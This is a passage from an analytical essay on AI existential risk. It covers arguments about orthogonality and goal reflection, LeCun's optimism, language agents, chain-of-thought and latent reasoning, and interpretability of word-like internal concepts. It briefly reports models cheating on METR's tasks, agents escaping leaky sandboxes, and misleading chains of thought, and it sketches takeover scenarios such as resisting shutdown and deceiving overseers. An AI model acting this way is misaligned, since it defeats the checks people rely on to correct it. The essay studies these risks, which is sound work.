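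Landgrebe and Smith broadened their argument in a book, *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022), which Janna Hastings's *In Our Own Image* (2024) notes came out only a few months before ChatGPT. The book argues that human intelligence belongs to a complex system, the brain and nervous system, and that nobody can model such a system in a way that lets it run on a computer. In the University at Buffalo's *New book co-written by UB philosopher claims AI will “never” rule the world* (2022), Smith says that overcoming the barriers would take a revolution in mathematics more significant than the invention of calculus. Language models have improved enormously since then without such a revolution.

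In *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, William Rapaport objects that Landgrebe and Smith show at most that general AI is impossible in practice with current mathematics, and that a machine may not need a perfect model. Landgrebe and Smith replied that they never demanded perfection, and that we can't even model a parrot dealing with a new situation while looking for food. But people built language models without first working out how a brain produces speech. People also hold conversations without being able to model each other exactly.

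The second edition of Landgrebe and Smith's *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2025) keeps the core argument, applies it to language models, and adds a chapter on the limits of physics. They regard AI systems as pieces of mathematics that can't think, feel or will. In a 2024 reply to critics, they said ChatGPT had changed nothing. They called it narrow AI because it can respond only to prompts about things in its training material, while a general intelligence has to deal with new situations.

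It is reasonable to expect a general intelligence to deal with new situations, but this is a different test from dialogue. Language models are also getting better at dealing with new situations. GPT-6 Astra's scores on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 are hard to explain if it can deal only with what was in its training data. According to Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026), the philosophers Eddy Chen and David Danks and two colleagues argue that language models already have human-level intelligence. Even someone who rejects that claim can doubt that machines can deal only with what they have seen before.

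Landgrebe and Smith think that a machine couldn't try to take over because it has no will. But AlphaZero wins games by choosing moves that lead to victory, whether or not it wants to win. Similarly, if a machine chose actions that kept it in control of a power station, the station's engineers would face the same problem even if the machine had no will. Landgrebe and Smith also hold that engineers can build a machine to do a job only if they have a mathematical model that predicts its behaviour. But companies have already released language models whose behaviour they can't fully predict, and that unpredictability is a reason to worry more about such systems.

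### Müller and Cannon on two kinds of intelligence

Müller and Cannon accept both premises of the risk argument but think they use "intelligence" in different senses. The claim that a superintelligence would escape our control concerns general intelligence, which is like ours but much greater. The orthogonality thesis concerns instrumental intelligence, the ability to find good ways to reach a given goal. If they are right, both premises can be true and the conclusion still doesn't follow.

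They then try giving "intelligence" the same meaning in both claims. If it means general intelligence, they doubt the orthogonality thesis, because people can reflect on their goals. Someone brought up to count grains of sand could ask whether this was worth doing, and stop. An intellect far greater than ours should be able to do the same.

Müller and Cannon doubt that instrumental intelligence would be enough to threaten humanity. AlphaZero is superhuman at chess but knows nothing about the world beyond the board. It could become dangerous only by considering things outside the game, such as the fact that it can't win if someone unplugs it. They compare a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to carry out his orders, with a general, who keeps reconsidering what the problem is and may give up a battle to win the war. They see no reason why a machine that could think as broadly as the general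 couldn't reflect on its goals.

Müller and Cannon illustrate this with AlphaGo+++, an imaginary Go program with superhuman instrumental intelligence. People who fear AI expect such a program to realise that it could win by robbing a bank and bribing its opponent, or by killing everyone. Müller and Cannon ask why it wouldn't also realise that keeping a promise is better than breaking it, or that some things matter more than Go.

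Häggström replies that the program could consider all these thoughts without accepting them. A very intelligent machine can consider whether the moon is made of green cheese, but its intelligence makes it less likely to conclude that the moon is made of it. If the program takes "better" to mean "leads to more wins at Go", it would reject Müller and Cannon's claim about promises as false, because keeping a promise is no better in that sense than breaking it when the number of wins is the same.

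Häggström also explains why a machine that reflected on its final goal would usually keep it. Suppose an AI whose goal is to make paperclips wonders whether its goal should be to preserve ecosystems instead. It would judge both goals by how many paperclips they would lead to, and switching would almost always lead to fewer. An exception would be if a more powerful AI threatened to destroy every paperclip unless the first AI switched, and promised a mountain of them if it did, in which case it would switch for the sake of paperclips. Häggström concludes that both premises need only instrumental intelligence.

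Häggström's reply assumes that a machine can have a stable final goal, which he admits makes his reasoning a little circular. The reply would fail if objective moral truths existed, any sufficiently intelligent agent could discover them, and discovering them made the agent act on them. He calls this combination the Moral Realism Tall Order, and philosophers disagree about every part of it. Even if it is true, people might not be safe, because the moral truth might favour replacing us with happier beings. Müller and Cannon themselves think there are some arguments that human extinction would be the best outcome. Häggström concludes that the Tall Order makes catastrophe less likely but doesn't rule it out. In 2021, he put the risk of an AI-related existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at around 10 per cent.

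When Müller and Cannon invited comments on their paper online, one critic pointed out that people with general intelligence have had goals as different as proving Fermat's last theorem and exterminating whole peoples. This is a strong objection, because people can reflect on their goals, and some have stuck to terrible ones. Müller and Cannon told another critic that they were looking for a sound argument that AI poses an existential risk, not denying that it does. They also said they expected reflection on goals not to have random results, but change that isn't random can still be for the worse, and they admitted they had no theory of how an agent judges its goals.

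Another critic brought up AIXI, which would keep its goal however intelligent it was. Müller and Cannon answer that AIXI can't reason about its goals at all. That is true, but AIXI would still outperform any person across an enormous range of environments. It seems to be just what they doubt could exist, an agent that is general enough to be dangerous but never questions its goals. However, AIXI is only a theoretical example.

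### Would a machine adopt a goal because it was better?

Müller and Cannon's argument would be reassuring if having the concept of a better goal gave a machine a reason to adopt one. By Evans's test for concepts, a machine that can think about goals and can think that one move is better than another must also be able to think that one goal is better than another. So if AlphaGo+++ had concepts in Evans's sense, it could have the thoughts that Müller and Cannon say it should have, but it still might not be motivated by them.

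An anthropologist might know a religion's food laws so well that believers ask her about unfamiliar dishes. She can explain which of two dinners better follows those laws and why, but she eats what she likes. Similarly, a language model trained on books about ethics might learn to predict accurately which acts people would call cruel. It could use these predictions to avoid cruel acts or to hide them.

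Some philosophers would say that the anthropologist's case differs from a moral one, because nobody fully understands that an act is wrong without having some motive to avoid it. On this view, a machine without moral motives doesn't have the concept of wrongness. But it could still predict what people will condemn and how they will try to prevent it, which is all it would need to know to outwit them. The machine might also have a reason to adopt the better goal whether or not it cares, just as a thief has a reason not to steal, but that reason won't protect people if the machine doesn't act on it.

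Müller and Cannon are right, though, that we shouldn't assume a machine's goals will stay fixed. Nobody wrote a single final goal into today's language models. Their behavior comes from human text and later training, so reasoning about their actions may well change how they act. Whether it changes for the better depends on what they have learned to value, or to act as if they valued.

### LeCun on extinction

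Yann LeCun isn't worried "at all" that AI will wipe out humanity, Forlini reports in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (2026). His view that language models are a poor route to real intelligence is easily confused with his view that engineers can make AI safe. He expressed both in Seoul in October 2026, according to the Korean news report *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (박, 2026). He said that current AI isn't smart enough to control humanity and that, outside mathematics and software, it just reproduces knowledge people have already built up. He also said that with proper safety standards, developing AI is safer than building jets, and that an AI with superhuman powers won't suddenly appear and take over, because AI advances gradually in many areas.

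The limits of language models could explain why LeCun isn't worried about today's systems, but not why he isn't worried about future ones, because he founded AMI Labs to build systems without those limits. De Agostini (2026), in *Yann LeCun contro il CEO di Anthropic Dario Amodei*, quotes him as saying that the company's world models are AI for the physical world and so aren't about language. If they work as he hopes, a failure to understand the physical world will no longer be a reason to think AI is harmless. His confidence about those machines has to come from his view that engineers can make them safe, which doesn't depend on whether intelligence requires language.

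In 2026, agents built on language models got into outside computer systems without authorisation. LeCun told Forlini that such incidents were "totally preventable". In his view, the agents did exactly what people had asked, and the closed environments meant to contain them, called sandboxes, were leaky and badly designed. He may be right about the cause. But people who accept the orthogonality thesis worry about this kind of machine, which does what its makers asked in a way they didn't want. LeCun also thinks many AI labs lack a basic understanding of cybersecurity, which is a reason to expect more preventable accidents.

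The comparison with jets is also of limited comfort. Engineers can test a wing without worrying that it will cheat, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on METR's tasks. Aviation also became safer because investigators could study each crash and airlines could change their practices before the next one. People wouldn't have that chance if an AI system did something from which they couldn't recover.

### What a dangerous system would need

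The case for AI risk may not need general intelligence. Fjelland agrees with Landgrebe and Smith that general AI is impossible but rejects their conclusion that machines will never rule the world. He thinks machines may do serious harm through their effects on people, even if they never literally take over. A virus can kill millions without any intelligence. Unlike a virus, AI might get round people's attempts to stop it, and it could do this with a few particular abilities.

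The table shows what three of these abilities add to the risk argument. In the last column, "having concepts" means being able to recombine ideas as freely as Evans requires or give reasons as McDowell requires.

| Ability | What it adds to the risk argument | Does it need full generality? | Does it need concepts in the philosopher's sense? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | The system can find steps towards its goal that nobody intended, such as preventing a shutdown. | No, but it has to work where the harm would occur, for example on computer networks. | No. MuZero plans with internal states that needn't match any human idea. |
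| Modelling people | The system can predict, deceive or persuade the people who might stop it. | Not in a narrow setting such as Diplomacy. Dealing with people in general probably requires language in practice. | No. Accurate predictions of what people believe and do are enough. |
| Self-improvement | A limited system could become a superintelligent one, perhaps before people noticed the danger. | Not for finding better algorithms. Running a whole research programme might need it. | Not for finding better algorithms. Good research judgement may need ideas that work reliably in new cases, but not perfect recombination. |

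The case for AI risk has to assume a more general AI if it predicts a worse outcome. Müller and Cannon accept that highly capable instrumental AI could do very significant damage, perhaps even cause a catastrophe, if people designed or used it badly. A program that could only find and exploit flaws in software might shut down hospitals and power stations across a country without being able to hold a conversation. But a system would need a much wider range of abilities to stay in control for years, because it would have to keep its computers running, repair its equipment and deal with people who kept changing their tactics.

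Those abilities would also have to be reliable. A dangerous AI system might have a weakness like KataGo's trouble with rings, but we can't count on it. KataGo's attackers could lose as many games as they liked, while people trying to regain control of a power grid might not get many attempts.

A single system wouldn't need all the abilities in the table. A language model could write convincing messages to a company's staff, and a separate program could plan an attack on the company's network. A criminal could supply the goal and do whatever the programs couldn't. In that case, it wouldn't matter much whether either program had concepts or could reflect on its goals.

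If dealing with people in general requires language in practice, the systems most likely to escape human control will be ones that have learned it, as many of today's systems have. A system without language would be more likely to do damage in one area, such as a power grid or a financial market. Safety rules that applied only to machines with general intelligence would not cover such a system.

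## Would an AI system that thinks in words be safer?

Language makes an AI system better at dealing with people, and so perhaps better at escaping their control. It might also make the system safer, because people could tell it what they want and read what it plans to do. *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe* (2023), by the philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, argues that the gain in safety is large. They think developers should build AI agents that store their beliefs, goals and plans as ordinary sentences.

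### Goals and plans in plain words

A language agent is a program built around a large language model. It keeps a file of sentences describing its observations, goals and plans. It repeatedly prompts the model with some of these sentences to get the next step, then adds the answer to the file.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's main example is Smallville, a simulated town that Joon Sung Park and colleagues built in 2023. Each resident begins with a short text about their job, relationships and goals. The program records what the resident observes, and a language model rates how important each observation is, draws general conclusions from the important ones, and writes a plan for the day. One resident's text gave him the goal of running in a local election. He spent the day asking people to vote for him, and by evening the whole town was discussing his chances. *AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini,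 2025) describes another resident, who had the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party and asked every guest what they would like to do there.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, designers must turn the goal into a numerical reward, and this often goes wrong. Researchers who wanted a program to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one rewarded it for the height of the red brick's underside. The program learned to turn the brick upside down instead. Someone could tell a language agent to put the red brick on the blue one, and it would not treat flipping the brick as success.

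A system can also learn the wrong goal from a correct reward. One program learned to use keys to open chests in a world with many chests and few keys. In a world with many keys and few chests, it kept collecting keys it had no use for. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini expect that a language agent would stop collecting keys once it had enough, because its language model understands what keys are for. If the agent made a bad plan, people could read the plan and stop the agent.

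To show how much this might matter, they start from Joe Carlsmith's estimates of the risk that people lose control of AGI. Each probability in the table assumes that AGI exists and that the earlier steps have happened.

| Step | Carlsmith's estimate | With large reductions | With modest reductions |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI that is unlikely to seek power is much harder to build than AGI that may seek it | 40% | 4% | 20% |
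| Some AGI systems meet situations that lead them to seek power | 65% | 32.5% | 49% |
| They permanently disempower humanity | 40% | 4% | 20% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| All four | about 10% | about 0.05% | about 1.9% |

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini offer the reduced figures only as illustrations. The final figure falls so far because they reduce three of the probabilities they multiply to get it. But all three reductions depend on the agent acting in line with its sentences. Suppose there is a one-in-five chance that advanced agents won't act this way, and that the risk then returns to 10 per cent. The overall risk would be about 2 per cent, forty times the lowest figure in the table.

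An agent that is easy to direct is also easy for criminals to direct. Yum, a critic, argues that making AI systems do what people want may therefore do more harm than good. Kirk-Giannini replies that he shares many of Yum's concerns, but that his and Goldstein's claim was about losing control of AI, not about its misuse.

### The network that reads the sentences

The sentences in an agent's file affect its behavior only when the language model, a neural network, processes them. Even if the file says that a resident wants to win the election fairly, the model's weights determine whether he offers to pay for votes.

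Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini accept that much of what happens inside the model is unreadable, but point out that the same is true of people. A woman can understand her neighbour's plans without knowing anything about his neurons. Her brain works much like his, though, so when he says he is going out for milk, she also has a good idea of what he won't do on the way. A language model can write the same sentence without having all the habits that usually go with it in a person.

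They also discuss an imaginary GPT-10 that has developed its own goals and writes party plans that secretly serve them. They think this would be difficult for two reasons. First, nobody tells the model that its answers control an agent. Second, its weights don't change while the agent is running, so it could pursue a long-term plan only by leaving notes in the agent's memory, where people could read them.

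The first reason is outdated, because developers now train language models to work as agents. The second is better, but a model doesn't need notes to act consistently if its weights lead it to make the same choice every time. For example, a model might slightly favour one coach company whenever it organises a school trip. Each plan would name the company openly and look reasonable, and nothing in the agent's memory would mention a preference.

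Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini suggest using a fairly modest model and improving the agent's memory and tools rather than the model itself, or having an older model check each plan. They contrast language agents with agents trained by reinforcement learning, but companies have since used reinforcement learning to train the language models inside their agents. This brings back the problem of choosing the right reward. GPT-5.6 Sol received METR's tasks in plain words and still cheated on some of them, although it could probably have worked out that METR didn't want this.

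Giving instructions in plain words solves part of the problem, because a language model can work out much of what a request leaves unsaid. But a model can understand an instruction without acting on it, and Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's argument works only if the model does both.

### Why models write out their steps

Most recent language models write a chain of thought before they answer. People can read it, but developers use it mainly because it improves the answers.

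A transformer passes each piece of text through a fixed number of layers. Suppose someone puts a coin under one of five cups and gives the model a list of 500 swaps. If the model has to answer immediately, it has the same number of layers to work with as it would for five swaps. If it writes down where the coin is after each swap, it has to work out only one swap at a time, because it can read its last answer and continue from there.

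William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal made this precise in "The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought" (2023). Transformers that answer at once can solve only problems that suit a shallow circuit, one that does many calculations side by side but few in a row. If a widely held conjecture in computer science is true, they can't follow the cups through arbitrarily long lists. A transformer can do this if it writes a number of steps proportional to the list's length. If the number of steps can grow as any fixed power of the input's length, such as its square or cube, transformers can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in time that grows as some such power. These results show what transformers could do with the right weights, but they don't guarantee that training will find those weights.

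The proofs don't require the steps to be in English. The model only needs to feed the result of one step into the next, and it could do this with numbers. Shibo Hao and colleagues tried this in 2024. Normally, a model turns its final internal vector into a word and then reads that word. Hao and colleagues trained a small model to take the vector itself as its next input, gradually replacing the written steps in its training examples with these vectors. On logic puzzles that required comparing several routes, it did better than a model that wrote its steps. It did worse than that model on school maths problems, but better than one that used no steps.

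The advantage on the logic puzzles may come partly from how much information a vector can hold. A word chosen from a list of 100,000 carries at most about 17 bits, while a vector of a thousand 16-bit numbers can carry up to 16,000. Hao and colleagues found signs that their model was representing several possible next steps at once, whereas a written step usually commits the model to one.

Jonas Geiping and colleagues (2025) trained a language model with a block of layers that it can run repeatedly before it produces each word. More repetitions improved its answers to reasoning problems, and its training didn't require examples of written reasoning. Like Hao and colleagues' model, it was much smaller than the leading commercial models.

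The Claude models that Anthropic has examined most closely still depend on text for long reasoning. Gurnee and colleagues wrote in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026) that a standard transformer can extend its deliberation beyond its fixed number of layers only by writing intermediate results and reading them back. This limit comes from the transformer's design, and Geiping's model shows that engineers can design language models differently. If latent reasoning became cheaper or more accurate than writing, companies would have a commercial reason to switch, and if they did, people would lose most of the text they can now read.

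### What happens between the words

Even a model that writes out its reasoning does a great deal of computation before each word. Anthropic's researchers have looked for signs of what form this computation takes. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (Anthropic, 2025) describes what they found in Claude 3.5 Haiku, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) gives the full account.

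The researchers asked the model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. In all three languages, smallness and oppositeness activated the same internal features, which are patterns of activity that stand for particular concepts. These triggered a feature for largeness, which the model then translated into the language of the question. Claude 3.5 Haiku shared more than twice the proportion of its features between languages as a smaller model did. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (Harrasse, Draye and colleagues, 2025) also reports highly similar features across languages in models trained on different language mixtures.

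So a model that answers in French doesn't do all its thinking in French. Anthropic compares the features shared between languages to a universal language of thought, but shared features need not be anything like words.

Gurnee and colleagues looked for internal patterns that are linked to words. They calculated, for each layer ℓ,

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

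Here *h*<sub>ℓ,*t*</sub> is the model's activity in layer ℓ at position *t* in the text. The fraction measures how much a tiny change to this activity would alter the final layer at the same position or a later one, *t*′. The symbol 𝔼 denotes an average over many positions in a thousand texts. Multiplying a layer's activity by *J* estimates its usual effect on the final layer. The model's last step then turns that estimate into a score for every word in its vocabulary. The highest-scoring words are those that the activity would make the model more likely to say, now or later, even if it never says them.

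For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the method found "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Swaps like this changed the answer to match the new concept for 70 per cent of 50 two-step questions in Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers also asked in Chinese for the opposite of "small" and found the English word "big" in the middle layers. Replacing it with "long" changed the answer to the Chinese word for "long". So at least some of the concepts that Claude shares between languages seem to be tied to English words.

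In an example from Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), replacing "France" with "China" changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language, continent and currency. This suggests that different parts of the network were using a single representation of the country. In Gurnee and colleagues' larger test with countries, months, animals and numbers, the swaps worked in only 76 of 192 cases. They worked best for countries and badly for numbers.

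These word-like patterns accounted for at most 10 per cent of the variation in the model's activity, and much of what the model did didn't depend on them. Gurnee and colleagues gave it a passage in Spanish and replaced the pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". The model then said that the passage was in French and, when asked for a famous author who wrote in the passage's language, named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when they asked it to continue the passage, it did so in fluent Spanish.

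Removing the strongest word-like patterns reduced the model's accuracy on two-step questions to almost zero, but it could still write fluently, judge whether a text was positive or negative, and answer multiple-choice questions. Removing them also harmed its answers to maths problems much less when it wrote out the steps. Gurnee and colleagues think the model was using the written steps to hold results that it would otherwise have had to hold internally.

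So language models do seem to use something like words for some of their reasoning, including reasoning they don't write down. But the method can find only concepts that match a single entry in the model's vocabulary, so it would miss an idea that had no short name. It found about 25 of these patterns active at a time, but Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues point out in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* that many overlap in meaning, and that further analysis suggested only about six distinct ideas.

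Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, reports in the same commentary that he has reproduced the main results with a different model, Qwen 3.6 27B. He doubts that the model's concepts correspond one-to-one to pieces of text. Many models process each digit as a separate piece of text, for example, but probably still have an internal concept of 22.

A list of words also leaves out a lot that a sentence would make clear. If the method finds "dog", "man" and "bite", a researcher still can't tell who bit whom. To work that out, they would need something like the role vectors that McCoy and colleagues found in other models.

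A model's account of its own thinking may also be wrong. Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 along two paths at once, one that estimates the total and one that works out the last digit. When Anthropic's researchers asked how it had found the answer, it described adding the digits and carrying the 1, the method taught in school. It had probably learned this explanation from human text, and learned to add separately. People also give false accounts of how they reached a decision, but the model's explanation would still mislead an engineer who needed to know how it added. Other researchers have found that a chain of thought can leave out something that influenced the model's answer.

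### Would a machine without language share our concepts?

Gurnee and colleagues suggest that word-like patterns may have a special role in language models because these models can only produce text. They predict that models that generate images could develop a visual counterpart. If that is right, nothing would lead a robot trained only on video and movement to organise its thinking around words. People could still understand it fairly well if its concepts matched human ones, because researchers could find the concepts and label them afterwards.

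John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, has proposed that AI systems and humans would share many concepts. His natural abstraction hypothesis starts from the observation that most details of a thing make no difference to anything far away from it. Someone who wants to know whether a balloon will burst can ignore the positions of individual gas molecules and consider the temperature, pressure and volume instead. A robot, an alien and a human engineer would all save effort by using these quantities, so all would probably discover them. Wentworth expects something similar of many everyday concepts, such as trees. In a 2023 review, Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner argued that the theorems behind the hypothesis fell well short of establishing it, and that it needed more experiments.

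In "The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" (2024), Minyoung Huh and colleagues used captioned pictures to compare language models with vision networks. For each picture, they found the other pictures that a vision network represented most similarly, and for each caption, the other captions that a language model represented most similarly. The two networks' representations match to the extent that they place the same items close together, such as the same beach scenes. More capable language models matched the vision networks better. Huh and colleagues suggest that networks with different data and goals are converging on a shared representation of the world, although the matches they found were far from complete.

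In 2025, Rishi Jha and colleagues reported a stronger result for text. They learned to translate one model's vectors into another's without examples of the same text encoded by both models. This would be very hard if the two models arranged their concepts in unrelated ways.

Neither experiment shows that a machine would share our concepts if it had learned nothing from us. Jha and colleagues' models had all learned from human writing. Huh and colleagues' vision networks learned from pictures people chose to take, so the networks may be converging partly on what interests people. AlphaZero is better evidence, since it learned chess without human games. Its network contained many human chess concepts, but also others that grandmasters had to study.

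Concepts that match in ordinary cases can also differ in unusual ones, as KataGo's trouble with ring-shaped groups shows. Suppose a warehouse robot has learned from video to represent people, and its representation matches ours for anyone standing, walking or sitting. An engineer finds this representation, labels it "person", and programs the robot never to drive into anything that activates it. But the representation doesn't activate for someone lying under a blanket, so the robot could drive into them.

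The hypothesis is also less plausible for concepts that depend on human customs. Temperature affects a robot whether or not it deals with people, but promises and debts matter only to someone who lives among people who recognise them. A language-free robot might therefore share our concept of a wall but have no equivalent of our concept of consent, even though consent would matter far more if the robot were looking after a patient.

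### Leaving people out

In "Thoughts on Human Models" (2019), Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant took almost the opposite approach to Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's, proposing more research on powerful AI systems that don't model people at all. A system that can't represent what people believe would find it hard to manipulate them. This would be a considerable advantage, since an AI system can now out-argue expert debaters.

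They also thought that people could check such a system's work more reliably. Suppose a system designs a bridge using only physics and the properties of steel. If experienced engineers then approve the design, that is good evidence that the bridge is safe. If the system has also learned what engineers approve of, their approval is weaker evidence, because the system could have aimed for it and found a design that looks safe to them but isn't.

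Kumar and Garrabrant recognised that leaving people out would make a system less useful. It couldn't work out what someone meant by a vague request, so people would have to specify exactly what they wanted. This would bring back the problem of the Lego brick's underside, which Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini hoped to avoid. The system could look for faster algorithms, as AlphaTensor did, or perhaps for new materials. It couldn't organise a school trip, advise a patient or settle a dispute, and AI that can do such things is worth a great deal of money.

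It would also be hard to make sure a system had no model of people. Removing human text wouldn't be enough, since Maia learned to predict people's mistakes from chess moves alone. A system trained on electricity use could learn when people go to bed. Its designers would have to keep out any data shaped by people's behaviour, or test whether the system had learned to predict people.

The two approaches could work together to some extent. A language model could turn an engineer's request for a bridge into exact requirements, and a separate system limited to knowledge of physics could produce the design. The engineer would have to check that the requirements matched what she meant, since the language model would contain a lot of knowledge about people even if the other system didn't. But she could test the design by calculating whether the bridge would carry the load, without understanding any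 of the concepts inside the system that produced it. A plan to reorganise a country's hospitals couldn't be tested that way, because whether it worked would depend on what doctors and patients did. For such a plan, people would probably want a system that could explain in words its predictions of how doctors and patients would behave, even though the same knowledge would make it better at manipulating them.
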